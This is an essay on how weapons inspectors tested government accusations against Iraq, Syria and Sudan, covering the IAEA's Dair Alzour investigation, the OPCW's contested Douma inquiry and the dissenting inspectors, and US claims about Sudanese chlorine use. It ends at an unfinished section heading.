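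The Carnegie Endowment (2005) drew attention to a passage near the end of the commission's chapter on Iraq about two CIA analysts who corrected the error after the war. Both lost their posts after questioning Curveball's reliability. One had led the team that found Curveball's personnel file.

Several allied intelligence services judged Curveball's core reporting reliable at a meeting in 2001, but they were all assessing the same man's story, so their agreement was not an independent check. The inspectors could add new evidence because they could visit the warehouse and read Iraq's rocket records, and their reputation did not depend on the CIA being right. They still needed information from governments. UNMOVIC could find the warehouse at Djerf al Nadaf because it had the intelligence file, and the IAEA could not expose the Niger documents as forgeries until it had them. Kelley says that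 the US government withheld the documents for months until a State Department official passed them on unofficially. The CIA's internal paper *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) says that the United States supplied them at the IAEA's request and expressed concern about their veracity.

On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. In the paper, dated 11 March, the CIA told government readers that it did not dispute his conclusion. The invasion began eight days later, and the CIA withdrew its own three reports on the sale in early April.

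## The bombed site at Dair Alzour in Syria, 2007 to the present

The nuclear accusations against Iraq were discredited once outsiders could check them. In 2008 the United States made a similar accusation against Syria, and this time the evidence inspectors later gathered supported it.

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large box-shaped building near the Euphrates in the eastern Syrian province of Dair Alzour. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. According to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks, the first explanations came from leaks by American and Israeli officials.

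The US government made its claims public on 24 April 2008. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said that the building had been a covert reactor capable of producing plutonium, that North Korea had helped Syria, and that there was good reason to believe the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Officials showed members of Congress photographs and a video. The Jerusalem Post reported that intelligence officials had high confidence in North Korea's involvement but less confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because the site had no reprocessing plant for separating plutonium from used fuel.

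### What was left to inspect

Syria demolished the ruin, bulldozed the ground and built a new building over the rubble, according to the Washington Institute (2008). Within seven weeks of the strike, it had removed much of the equipment and buried the rest. Syria said that the bombed building had been a military installation with no nuclear purpose, and later that its function was missile-related.

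IAEA inspectors visited the site on 23 June 2008, whereas the United States had opposed any inspection of the ruins at Al-Shifa. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), the first of several reports with that title, records that Syria opened every building on the site for the one-day visit. Syria gave the inspectors no documents about the destroyed building and no access to three other locations that governments had linked to it. Satellite images showed that, soon after the IAEA asked to visit those locations, workers landscaped them and removed large containers.

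The water pipes were some of the best evidence still above ground. The IAEA (2011) found that before the strike the river pumps had been able to feed the destroyed building, and that another pipe ran from the building back to the river. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian treatment plant about five kilometres away, but the IAEA found that nothing had connected them to the plant until after the strike, when Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the plant. The pumps could have cooled a reactor with a heat output of 25 megawatts, and a missile building would not have needed them. Syria also argued that the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but the inspectors saw all the river pumps running.

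The inspectors had to study the building itself from pictures. No company could sell them sharp satellite images from the first weeks after the strike, so they relied on images from two governments, which showed what looked like a central hall, a round radiation shield and a pond for used fuel. A radar image that the IAEA obtained itself was consistent with them. The layout resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA wrote only that the American photographs of a reactor vessel were "not inconsistent" with its own estimate of the dimensions.

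### How environmental sampling works

Working with uranium spreads tiny particles of it, which can stay on surfaces and in soil for years. To collect them, inspectors put on fresh gloves, rub a clean cotton cloth over a surface such as a ledge or an air duct, and seal the cloth in two bags, one inside the other. Outdoors they can also collect soil. Several laboratories then analyse the samples, along with unused cloths as controls.

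The chemists usually look for single particles, because almost all soil contains some uranium, and dissolving a sample and measuring it all together would hide the evidence. A uranium oxide particle one thousandth of a millimetre across contains about five trillionths of a gram of uranium. One gram of ordinary soil, at about three parts per million, contains roughly 600,000 times as much.

Instead, they move the particles to a small disc and search it for uranium. One instrument fires a beam of ions at a particle, knocks atoms loose and sorts them by mass to measure the proportion of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, more of enriched uranium, and often only 0.2 to 0.3% of depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment. Even a particle this small contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, enough to tell these types apart.

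That measurement cannot distinguish refined natural uranium from ore, because chemical refining leaves the proportion of uranium-235 unchanged. To tell them apart, the chemists examine the particle's shape and its other elements under an electron microscope. In ore, uranium is bound up with other minerals, and refining removes most of them. The IAEA calls the refined material "anthropogenic natural uranium" because people have processed it chemically but it still has the mix of uranium atoms found in nature.

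### The particles and the missiles

The samples from June 2008 contained a significant number of natural uranium particles produced by human activity, of a type not found in Syria's declared stocks. They also contained graphite and stainless steel. A reactor of the alleged type uses graphite to slow neutrons, but the graphite particles were too small to test for purity, and the steel could have had other uses.

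Syria replied that Israeli missiles were the "only explanation" for the uranium. It also pointed out that one sample had contained three particles while four others, taken within 30 metres, had contained none. The second objection is a reasonable warning against relying on a few particles, though uneven results are not surprising at a site that bulldozers have turned over. Further analysis found more particles.

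In February 2009 the IAEA (2009) judged that there was a "low probability" that the uranium had come from missiles, because the particles' uranium-235 content, chemistry and shape were all inconsistent with uranium munitions. Such munitions generally contain depleted uranium, but the particles were natural uranium. The agency left its measurements out of the report, so outside chemists could not check the comparison.

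Inspectors could have tested Syria's explanation directly by examining debris from the building and the missiles. The IAEA repeatedly asked Syria for access to the debris and for any studies it had made of the bombing, but received neither. This counts against Syria, which would have had good reason to produce a contaminated missile fragment if it had one. Syria argued that it owed no more information because the site was military. The IAEA answered that its agreement with Syria had no exemption for military sites, and offered arrangements to protect secrets. Israel wrote that it "could not have been the source" of the uranium, but did not answer a request for details of its munitions.

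The same method can support an accused state, as it did in a smaller dispute in Damascus. Inspectors had found undeclared particles of anthropogenic natural uranium at a research reactor there. Syria first blamed reference materials and a transport container, but the IAEA tested both and found no such particles. Syria then said the particles came from unreported experiments with uranium it had produced at Homs. In April 2011 it let inspectors test this explanation by taking samples at Homs, but it never allowed an equivalent test at Dair Alzour. The Homs results were consistent with the explanation, and the IAEA returned the matter to routine monitoring.

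### "Very likely" a reactor

In November 2008 the IAEA still could not rule out a non-nuclear use for the building. In April 2011 a news story quoted Yukiya Amano, Mohamed ElBaradei's successor as head of the agency, as saying that the site had been a reactor under construction. His spokesperson issued a correction, IAEA (2011) *Clarification on Syria*, which denied that the agency had concluded the site was "definitely" a reactor. On 24 May the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

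The agency did not give a numerical probability for "very likely". It explained in a footnote that it is impossible to prove absolutely whether a state is complying, and that it must draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. It had obtained no new samples from the site since 2008. Its greater confidence came from further analysis of the building, the pipes and the uranium, and from Syria's failure to support its own account.

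Purchasing records provided a little more evidence. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after the strike. The IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear purpose. It made no judgment about the three other locations, where it had neither samples nor access.

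The case for a reactor was stronger than any single piece of evidence because the pieces came from different sources. A government could have doctored a photograph, but that would not explain the return pipe in the ground or the uranium in the soil. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

### The hidden fuel

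Inspectors finally took samples at the three related locations in 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, reported the results in September 2025 (quoted in Arms Control Today, 2025). One location had a significant number of natural uranium particles produced by human activity. Some were consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel. This uranium is very unlikely to have come from the missiles that hit Dair Alzour, because it was found at a different site.

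After Assad fell in December 2024, the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025, according to *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025). On 17 July 2026 his government wrote to the agency about an undeclared site, and Grossi and his inspectors went there in August. They had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

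The IAEA confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, adds that the agency found the fuel had been made in Syria. Yongbyon's reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so the rods would have been about enough to fill a reactor of the same kind. The particles of 2008 may also have come from this fuel, if workers or equipment carried dust from the fuel plant to the reactor. Chemists could test this by comparing the particles with the rods.

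At Dair Alzour, Syrian teams were meanwhile digging up the remains of the building in coordination with the IAEA. Inspectors who returned on 29 August saw cooling infrastructure "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to the agency's confidential report of 1 September, quoted in the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). News accounts differ on what the report confirmed. Murphy wrote that it confirmed a reactor under construction, but a later story, Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, said that it confirmed the reactor was "very likely". The agency did list the reactor among the facilities that Syria should have declared. Together with the tonnes of matching fuel in storage, this evidence makes an innocent explanation very unlikely.

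Inspectors examined the uranium themselves, and a government could not easily fake 55 tonnes of fuel rods. Their examination mattered because the new government had an interest in exposing its predecessor and improving its standing abroad, so its word alone would not have been enough evidence.

It is harder to prove what Assad's government meant to do with the plutonium. Grossi called the design "very efficient" at producing material for nuclear weapons but said that "intentions cannot be judged". As a rule of thumb, a reactor like this makes a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. Running at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would make 6 or 7 kilograms annually, about enough for one bomb. The IAEA also linked one of the three other locations to "planned reprocessing activities", which weakens the main reason American officials had given for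 doubting a weapons programme.

North Korea's role is still unclear. According to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026), Grossi said he had no instruction to investigate it further. The article also quotes the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, which complained that the report did not supply the missing information about North Korea or the full extent of the project. On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus to end its finding of non-compliance, and encouraged Syria to continue the excavation.

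### The strike and the lost evidence

In an April 2008 statement published by the IAEA, ElBaradei complained that Israel's use of force undermined "the due process of verification". That November he reported that the strike and the late information had "severely hampered" his inspectors. In a cable, *IAEA/Syria* (2008), the U.S. Mission to the UN in Vienna objected to this passage because he had not expressed similar concern about Syria's possible concealment. The objection was fair, because Syria had removed the equipment and buried the ruins. In 2026 Grossi thought it very possible that the Syrians had also set off explosions at the site to obstruct an investigation.

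The United States could have told the IAEA earlier. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, American intelligence concluded in the spring of 2007 that the building was a reactor, months before the strike. Inspectors could then have asked to visit while it was standing. Syria might have refused or stalled until the reactor was running, when bombing it could have spread radioactive material. That risk is the best argument for striking without waiting for an inspection. But Syria could not have hidden a building of that size from satellites, and a refusal would have been evidence.

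The silence after the strike is harder to defend on those grounds. US officials told The Washington Times (2008) that they had kept the intelligence secret for seven months to avoid provoking Syrian retaliation. Preventing a war was a serious reason, but Syria cleared the site in the first seven weeks. A confidential message to the IAEA in September 2007 might have got inspectors to the ruins, or at least put a Syrian refusal on record, without a public accusation.

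The bombs also left the fuel untouched. The uranium stayed in Syria through more than a decade of civil war, and the IAEA did not learn where it was hidden until the new government's letter in July 2026.

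## Barzah and Douma in Syria, 2018 to 2026

Syria's chemical weapons programme led to a second dispute over a bombed building. On 14 April 2018, American missiles destroyed the Barzah research centre in Damascus, which the United States, Britain and France called a chemical weapons site. In the same operation, British and French missiles hit other targets near Homs. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice and reported nothing wrong, whereas the IAEA had never seen the building at Dair Alzour before Israel destroyed it. The allies were retaliating for an alleged chlorine attack a week earlier on Douma, a rebel-held town near the capital. Inspectors were just arriving in Syria to investigate the allegation, and their inquiry later divided the OPCW's staff.

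### Barzah before the strike

Barzah belonged to the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, Syria's main state body for weapons research. In early 2015 inspectors disclosed that they had found traces of sarin and VX precursors at one of the centre's sites, where Syria had declared no such work. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council decided that inspectors should visit Barzah and Jamrayah, another of the centre's sites, twice a year. They first visited in February and March 2017 and returned that November. In March 2018 the OPCW reported that the November samples contained no chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that the team had seen no activity inconsistent with the convention.

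A few weeks later, the Pentagon described Barzah as a centre for developing, producing and testing chemical and biological weapons, and said 76 missiles had hit it. The allies answered the inspectors' result only indirectly. In an assessment published on the day of the strike, the French government accused Syria of hiding many of the research centre's activities from the OPCW and of declaring Barzah only in 2018. This was a good reason to distrust Syria's declarations, but it did not show what was in the laboratories that April. The allies published no samples or documents from inside the building.

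The inspectors and the allies could both have been right. A clean sample from November is weak evidence about the following April, and staff who expect two visits a year can clear a lab bench before inspectors arrive. Research on a nerve agent may need only a few grams. Military-scale production would have been much harder to hide, so the inspectors' result counts more against that part of the accusation. The inspectors were due to return in 2018, so the allies could have told the OPCW which rooms to sample.

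### What later samples showed

Inspectors returned to Barzah and Jamrayah from 6 to 11 November 2018, nearly seven months after the strike, according to the OPCW (2018). Al-bab (2020), a Middle East website run by British journalist Brian Whitaker, reported that one sample from Barzah contained ethyl ethylphosphonate. The laboratories said this compound "could be the primary hydrolysis product" of a chemical on Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list, which includes nerve agents.

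Hydrolysis, a reaction with water, breaks sarin and VX down into compounds with a methyl group. Ethyl ethylphosphonate has an ethyl group in that position, so if it came from a nerve agent, the agent was probably a less common relative of those two. The compound could also have an innocent source, because it is on the treaty's second list, which covers some chemicals with commercial uses.

Syria said it would look into the finding, but two years later it had not given the OPCW an adequate explanation. A United Nations disarmament official later told the Security Council that Syria had still not provided the information. The inspectors had also noticed construction at both sites. Such work can remove or bury residues, and they advised Syria to notify the OPCW before doing it. The OPCW reported that a sixth round of inspections, in November 2019, again found no substances or activities inconsistent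 with the treaty.

The residue gives some support to the allies' case. It suggests that someone at Barzah had worked with a nerve agent or a closely related compound, and Syria's failure to explain it makes an innocent source less likely. But such compounds can last for years, so the residue may date from before Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. In that case, Syria would have concealed an old programme but not necessarily continued it. A single residue also cannot show that Barzah was producing weapons when the missiles hit.

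By then, inspectors were mainly concerned with what Syria had not declared. The last two declared production facilities were demolished in June 2018, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. The OPCW still could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and the number of unresolved questions about it had grown.

### Two weeks to reach Douma

The alleged attack on Douma took place on the evening of 7 April 2018, and videos soon showed dozens of bodies in a residential building, some with foam around the mouth and nose. Syria and Russia, its main ally, denied that a chemical attack had occurred and invited the OPCW to investigate. Its team reached Damascus on 14 April, but officials said they could not guarantee the team's safety in Douma. When a UN security party went ahead to check the route, a crowd gathered at one site, and at another the party came under fire and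 someone set off an explosive. The inspectors visited their first site on 21 April and a second on 25 April.

During those two weeks, Russian military police had access to Douma and no neutral party guarded the evidence. Kenneth Ward, the US ambassador to the OPCW, raised concerns that Russia had tampered with the site, which the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, denied. Russians could have removed evidence of an attack, but rebels could also have staged some before they left.

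Chlorine use is particularly hard to prove after a delay. The gas disperses quickly and leaves no breakdown product as distinctive as those of sarin. It reacts with wood and other materials to form chlorinated organic compounds, but household bleach can also form some of these, and certain wood preservatives contain them. Investigators therefore need to measure how much of each compound is present and compare the amounts with those in similar buildings that were not attacked.

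### The 2018 and 2019 reports

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission issued an interim report in July 2018. The mission had found various chlorinated organic compounds but no nerve agents or their breakdown products. It needed more time to study the compounds and two gas cylinders at the scene.

In its final report of 1 March 2019, the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It said the chemical contained reactive chlorine and was likely chlorine gas. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible.

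In its report, the mission was more cautious about what caused the deaths. It had no autopsy records or samples from the bodies, and it said it could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical. People arguing publicly about the report have often overlooked that evidence of a chlorine release in the building is not enough to show that chlorine killed the people in it.

### Ian Henderson and the cylinders

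Two yellow cylinders were central to the case. One lay on a balcony beside a hole into the room below. The other lay on a bed, having apparently come through the roof and bounced off the floor. If they had fallen from the air, the Syrian government was almost certainly responsible, because the rebels had no aircraft.

A 15-page engineering study of the cylinders by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, leaked in May 2019. He considered it more likely that both cylinders were placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), a detailed account by a critic of the dissenters, points out that he wrote only of probabilities. An activist group of academics that published the study went much further, saying the attack was staged "beyond reasonable doubt".

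The OPCW replied that the study pointed towards those responsible and was therefore outside the mission's mandate, according to al-bab (2019). It had passed the study to its new Investigation and Identification Team, which, unlike the mission, could name perpetrators. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General at the time, also said that Henderson had worked with incomplete information. An internal inquiry did not count Henderson as a member of the mission, although his supporters do.

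The OPCW's first reply is weak, because whether a cylinder fell or was carried upstairs affects not only who was responsible but also whether there was an attack at all, which the mission did have to decide. The final report discussed how the cylinders had damaged the buildings and used calculations by outside experts, who found the damage consistent with a fall. The OPCW could hardly then dismiss the opposite finding as an accusation. Its second reply is stronger, because an engineer without all the measurements can reach a wrong result. But readers could not judge how much was missing, because the OPCW published neither the study nor a technical response to it.

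Some evidence also suggests that Russia had seen Henderson's work before the public did. On 26 April 2019, it sent the OPCW a letter that made strikingly similar points about the cylinders. This is relevant to the leak, but not to whether his engineering was right.

Nobody can now examine the cylinders. After a stand-off with the Syrian government, they were sealed in containers that Syria was not to move without the OPCW's written consent. According to al-bab (2021), Syria reported in 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them at a site about 60 kilometres from where they were supposed to be. The OPCW (2021) confirms that Syria reported an attack on a military facility on 8 June, and that three requests for information about the damage went unanswered. Syria had claimed that rebels planted the cylinders. If it believed this, it had good reason to preserve them, so their loss counts against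 its account but does not disprove it.

### Brendan Whelan and the toxicologists

The other dissenter, Brendan Whelan, was a chemist on the mission and the main author of its first draft report. He went to Damascus but not to Douma, because he had not completed the required training. He left the OPCW in the summer of 2018, six months before the final report.

His most important objection concerns a meeting in Germany in June 2018, when he and his colleagues asked military toxicologists about the videos of the victims. The Independent's *The Syrian conflict is awash with propaganda*, an opinion article, quotes leaked minutes according to which the experts were "conclusive" that the symptoms did not match chlorine. They thought so much foam could not have appeared in the short time between the alleged attack and the videos. According to the journalist Maté, one of Whelan's most active supporters,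 they also found it odd that the victims had apparently collapsed in piles without escaping, and they raised the possibility that the scene had been staged. The final report did not mention the meeting or the experts' opinion.

The toxicologists' objection about foam depends on the dose and the timing. Chlorine damages the lungs, which then fill with fluid. This usually takes hours after moderate exposure but can happen much faster after severe exposure. The objection would therefore be strong if the gas was dilute or filming began within minutes of exposure, and weaker if the gas was very concentrated and filming began later.

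The final report did not say what had killed the victims, so Maté overstates the conflict when he writes that the toxicologists' opinion would have "explicitly contradicted" it. The opinion was still relevant to the report's main conclusion. If chlorine did not kill the victims, investigators would need to explain what else killed more than 40 people in the same building on the same evening. Supporters of the staging theory have not shown how the victims died either.

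Whelan also objected to the treatment of the chemical samples. In his own account, he says that the levels of trichlorophenols, a group of chlorinated compounds, were no higher than one would expect in the natural environment, and that the report left this out (Whelan, 2026). The objection is reasonable, because the presence of such a compound means little without its concentration. If he was right about the normal level, the chemical evidence would be considerably weaker, though this would not show that there was no chlorine.

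The OPCW's replies to these points were mostly general. Arias told member states in February 2020 that both dissenters "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry*, in Arab News, reports that the mission did most of its work after Whelan had left, according to the OPCW's inquiry. This may explain why he did not know about later analysis, and al-bab says the final report dealt with most of the disputed material from his draft. But later work could not make the toxicologists' opinion irrelevant, and Maté says the OPCW has never explained why it left that opinion out.

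Whelan's supporters say that managers tried to replace his draft interim report of more than 100 pages with a version that wrongly claimed evidence of a chemical attack, and that he stopped them by emailing a protest. The OPCW says that the drafters, including Whelan, agreed in writing to the 34-page version it published. Both statements may be true, because they concern different versions. The draft was less definite than some of its admirers claimed, since it listed an incident unrelated to chemicals as one possible explanation for the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack.

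**Access to the Director-General.** Whelan wrote to Arias in March and April 2019. Arias replied in June. By Whelan's account, the letter addressed none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In August Whelan asked two former colleagues to help him reach Arias. The chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan notes that the chief of cabinet had been France's representative to the OPCW when France took part in the strikes. The OPCW would have done better to let someone else handle the complaint, though this does not show that the chief of cabinet acted improperly.

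### The 2023 report

The Investigation and Identification Team worked on Douma for nearly two years and published its findings in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, flying from Dumayr airbase under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped the two cylinders. The cylinder on the balcony had released chlorine that spread through the building and killed 43 people the team identified by name, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

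The team considered data from 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses. It also modelled how the cylinders would have fallen and how gas would have spread, and examined alternative explanations that Syria and others had suggested. Its inquiry was broader than the mission's and directly addressed the question Henderson had raised, but it was not fully independent of the earlier one. The same organisation ran both, the second relied partly on the same samples and images, and the cylinders had disappeared.

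The team also consulted a toxicologist, who considered the victims' symptoms "overall, consistent with exposure to chlorine gas in very high concentrations". This may answer the German experts, since a very high concentration could explain both why the victims died so quickly and why they did not escape. Maté objects that the toxicologist assessed only witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam in the videos. If so, the two opinions were based on different evidence, and the disagreement remains. The OPCW did not name the toxicologist, so other specialists cannot ask the toxicologist about this.

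The case that a helicopter dropped the cylinders is stronger than the case that rebels staged the attack. A helicopter drop explains the deaths, the cylinders and the chlorinated compounds together, and it fits other attacks that the same team also attributed to the Tiger Forces, such as the one on Kafr Zeita in 2016. But those attacks do not resolve the toxicologists' objection to the evidence from Douma, and the OPCW has needlessly made this part of its case harder to trust.

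### The tribunal's ruling on Whelan

After its inquiry, the OPCW censured Whelan in 2020 and barred him from working there again. He appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment disputes at many international bodies. TRANSCEND Media Service's *'Highly Protected'* (2026) links to the ruling as Judgment 5122. The ruling became widely known on 30 April 2026, though al-bab says the tribunal had issued it about six months earlier.

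Whelan's critics and supporters largely agree on what the tribunal decided. It set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the organisation had punished him without properly telling him of the charges or giving him due process. *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a sympathetic account by Almassian, reports that the tribunal awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. He had originally asked for €350,000.

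The tribunal did not decide whether there had been a chemical attack, whether the toxicologists were right, or whether managers had manipulated the reports. Almassian considers the ruling politically important but says it did not settle the dispute over the Douma evidence. Whelan calls the ruling the correction of "a single wrongdoing", though he believes the proceedings confirmed his wider complaints.

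The ruling still affects how one should read the OPCW's earlier statements. The OPCW's 2020 inquiry accused Henderson and Whelan of "deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality". It found too little evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's study, but said he had shared confidential information with people who had no need to know it. Al-bab reports that when the investigators invited Whelan to an interview, he replied with questions and demands about their procedure. Those questions look more reasonable now than they did in 2020, because the tribunal found that he had not been properly told of the charges. After the ruling, the disciplinary finding is also no longer a reason to dismiss his scientific objections, which the OPCW should have answered on their merits anyway.

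Al-bab understands that the tribunal also called for the inquiry report to be withdrawn, because of flaws in the procedure and not in the report's conclusions. The report was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026.

The OPCW complained to the tribunal that Whelan's letters to Arias contained information from toxicologists that "was not included in the Final Report". Maté calls this an admission of censorship. In that sentence the OPCW confirms that it left the information out, but doesn't say why. Managers may have wanted to protect a conclusion they had already reached, or they may have thought that later advice had replaced the German opinion. The OPCW could settle this by publishing its reasons.

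Another disclosure concerns Whelan's last weeks at the OPCW. In July 2018 member states sent questions about the interim report, and the team leader would not let Whelan see them. The OPCW told the tribunal that Whelan had completed his handover on 12 July and came to the office every day to demand access. Whelan says that he asked once, and he quotes a letter in which Arias wrote that Whelan remained on the team until 3 August. The letter supports Whelan's account of the date but is not evidence of how often he asked.

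### Syria since Assad's fall

The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 gave inspectors far better access. In March and April 2025 they visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, including facilities of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, and met its new head. According to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025), the new authorities gave the inspectors all the support they needed. The OPCW has had a continuous presence in the country since October 2025.

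The evidence so far suggests that Assad's government concealed a great deal. DW reports that it had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now says that over 100 more may have been involved. By March 2026 inspectors had visited 20 of them and collected 19 samples. The OPCW reported that a sample taken at one location in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products, and that samples from another, visited that November, contained signs of nerve agents. The inspectors took four more samples at the first location in January 2026 to clarify the result. According to al-bab, by the spring they thought that Syria might have been required to declare at least four of the locations.

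Documents may be more informative than samples. The inspectors collected about 6,000 documents from the sites they visited in 2025, and the new government handed over more than 50,000 pages in January 2026. The OPCW has also asked Syria for military logs and flight records that may be relevant to its open investigations. A genuine log from Dumayr airbase for 7 April 2018 could confirm or seriously weaken the 2023 finding on Douma, and the centre's files could show what its staff did at Barzah.

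The OPCW's March 2026 statement did not name the locations where samples tested positive, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them are connected to Barzah. The findings are good evidence that Syria lied about its programme as a whole, and they make the allies' suspicion of the research centre more plausible, but they do not show that Barzah was an active weapons site in April 2018.

Access has not solved every problem. Near Aleppo, 75 cylinders went missing after the OPCW had advised Syria to leave them in place. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw only parts that might have come from them. Syria is investigating the disappearance. The new government has less reason than Assad's to hide old weapons, but inspectors still need to see the evidence before anyone scraps it.

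In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council approved faster destruction of any remaining chemical weapons on site, according to the OPCW (2026). In July 2026 the Council adopted plans to destroy part of a newly declared stockpile at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including materials used to make a nerve agent, AP (2026) reported. It also restored the voting and other rights that Syria had lost in April 2021. Sixty-six states co-sponsored the decision to restore them, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

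### What to publish when experts disagree

The OPCW had serious reasons to keep its Douma investigation confidential. Witnesses could have faced reprisals from Assad's government, and in April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian agents trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network. Publishing every draft would also discourage inspectors from writing down tentative ideas, and governments would quote whichever ideas suited them.

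Disclosing a genuine result without the rest of the file can also mislead. In 2018 Lavrov read out a confidential laboratory result from the Skripal case that mentioned BZ, an incapacitating chemical. He suggested that BZ had poisoned the victims, but the OPCW then explained that the BZ belonged to a control sample.

But the disagreement over Douma became public despite confidentiality, through leaks chosen by people who wanted to discredit the report. The OPCW then had to defend a report that did not mention the disagreement. In a statement carried by TRANSCEND Media Service, a panel that heard Whelan's evidence in 2019 argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to express differing observations. The treaty's rules do allow such observations to be attached to an inspection report, but they do not require them to be published, and the mission in Syria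 worked partly outside the standard procedures.

An invented example shows how leaving out an expert opinion can mislead readers. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that chlorine killed the victims of an attack, which is odds of 4 to 1. One group of toxicologists then rejects chlorine. The reader expects such experts to reject it in 10% of cases where chlorine was the cause and 70% of cases where it wasn't, so the odds fall to 4 to 7, or about 36%. A second toxicologist accepts chlorine, which the reader expects in 90% of chlorine cases and 30% of others, so the odds triple to 12 to 7, or about 63%. If the published report leaves out the first opinion, the reader will instead be about 92% sure. The second opinion may be the better one, and other evidence may settle the matter, but the omission makes the case look much stronger than it is.

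A sensible rule would be to publish any disagreement that could change a careful reader's confidence in a main conclusion. The report could state the technical question, each answer and the reasons for it, the evidence each expert had seen, and why the majority rejected the minority view. It would not need to name anyone. For Douma, this would have meant a page each on the German toxicologists and Henderson's calculations, plus the measured levels of the chlorinated compounds with suitable comparisons. If even a summary would endanger a witness, the OPCW could let experts nominated by several member states read the full file and publish their verdict.

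Such a rule would have helped undecided readers understand why the OPCW preferred one expert's answer to another's, though it would not have satisfied Russia or the activists who were certain from the start that the attack was staged. The OPCW could still publish this material on Douma, including its reasons for setting the German opinion aside.

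## Alleged chlorine use in Sudan, 2024 to 2026

The Sudanese army allegedly dropped chlorine on an oil refinery in September 2024. By the end of November 2026, the OPCW had not sent anyone to investigate, whereas its inspectors reached Douma in two weeks. The army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The United States accuses the army of using chemical weapons in that war, and the army denies it.

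### The accusation and the sanctions

The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported in January 2025 that the army had used chemical weapons at least twice in remote areas, according to TASS's *Sudan says US ignored proposal to verify chemical weapons data* (2026). The US government sanctioned Burhan that month. Evidence that he knew of the weapons was a key factor in that decision, according to a later New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted as *Secret dossier adds to evidence of chemical weapons in Sudan* (2026).

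In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined, under a 1991 US law, that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons during 2024. The State Department announced the determination in May, and the first sanctions under that law took effect in late June. The National reports that they suspended most US aid and banned arms sales. Washington announced a second round in June 2026 because Sudan had not met the legal conditions for returning to compliance. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) dates these sanctions to 20 July and adds that they stopped Sudan's state-owned airlines from flying to or from the United States.

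The US government has published very little to support the determination. The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, delivered to the OPCW's Executive Council in October 2025, attributed the finding to "careful study". A month later, the United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* attributed it to "rigorous analysis". Neither statement named a place, date or victim, so an outside expert who wanted to check the finding would not have known which attack to investigate. Only the November statement mentioned chlorine, as something that international media had alleged.

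In March 2026 American diplomats asked Sudan to declare its production facilities and chemical munitions, and threatened to reconsider its seat on the Executive Council. At the Council's session of 7 to 10 July, they also called for inspectors to have immediate and unrestricted access. The State Department later said that sanctions would remain until Sudan had destroyed all its chemical weapons and production facilities under international verification. Sudan could meet that condition only if it has such weapons, since otherwise it would have nothing to destroy.

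### Sudan's answers

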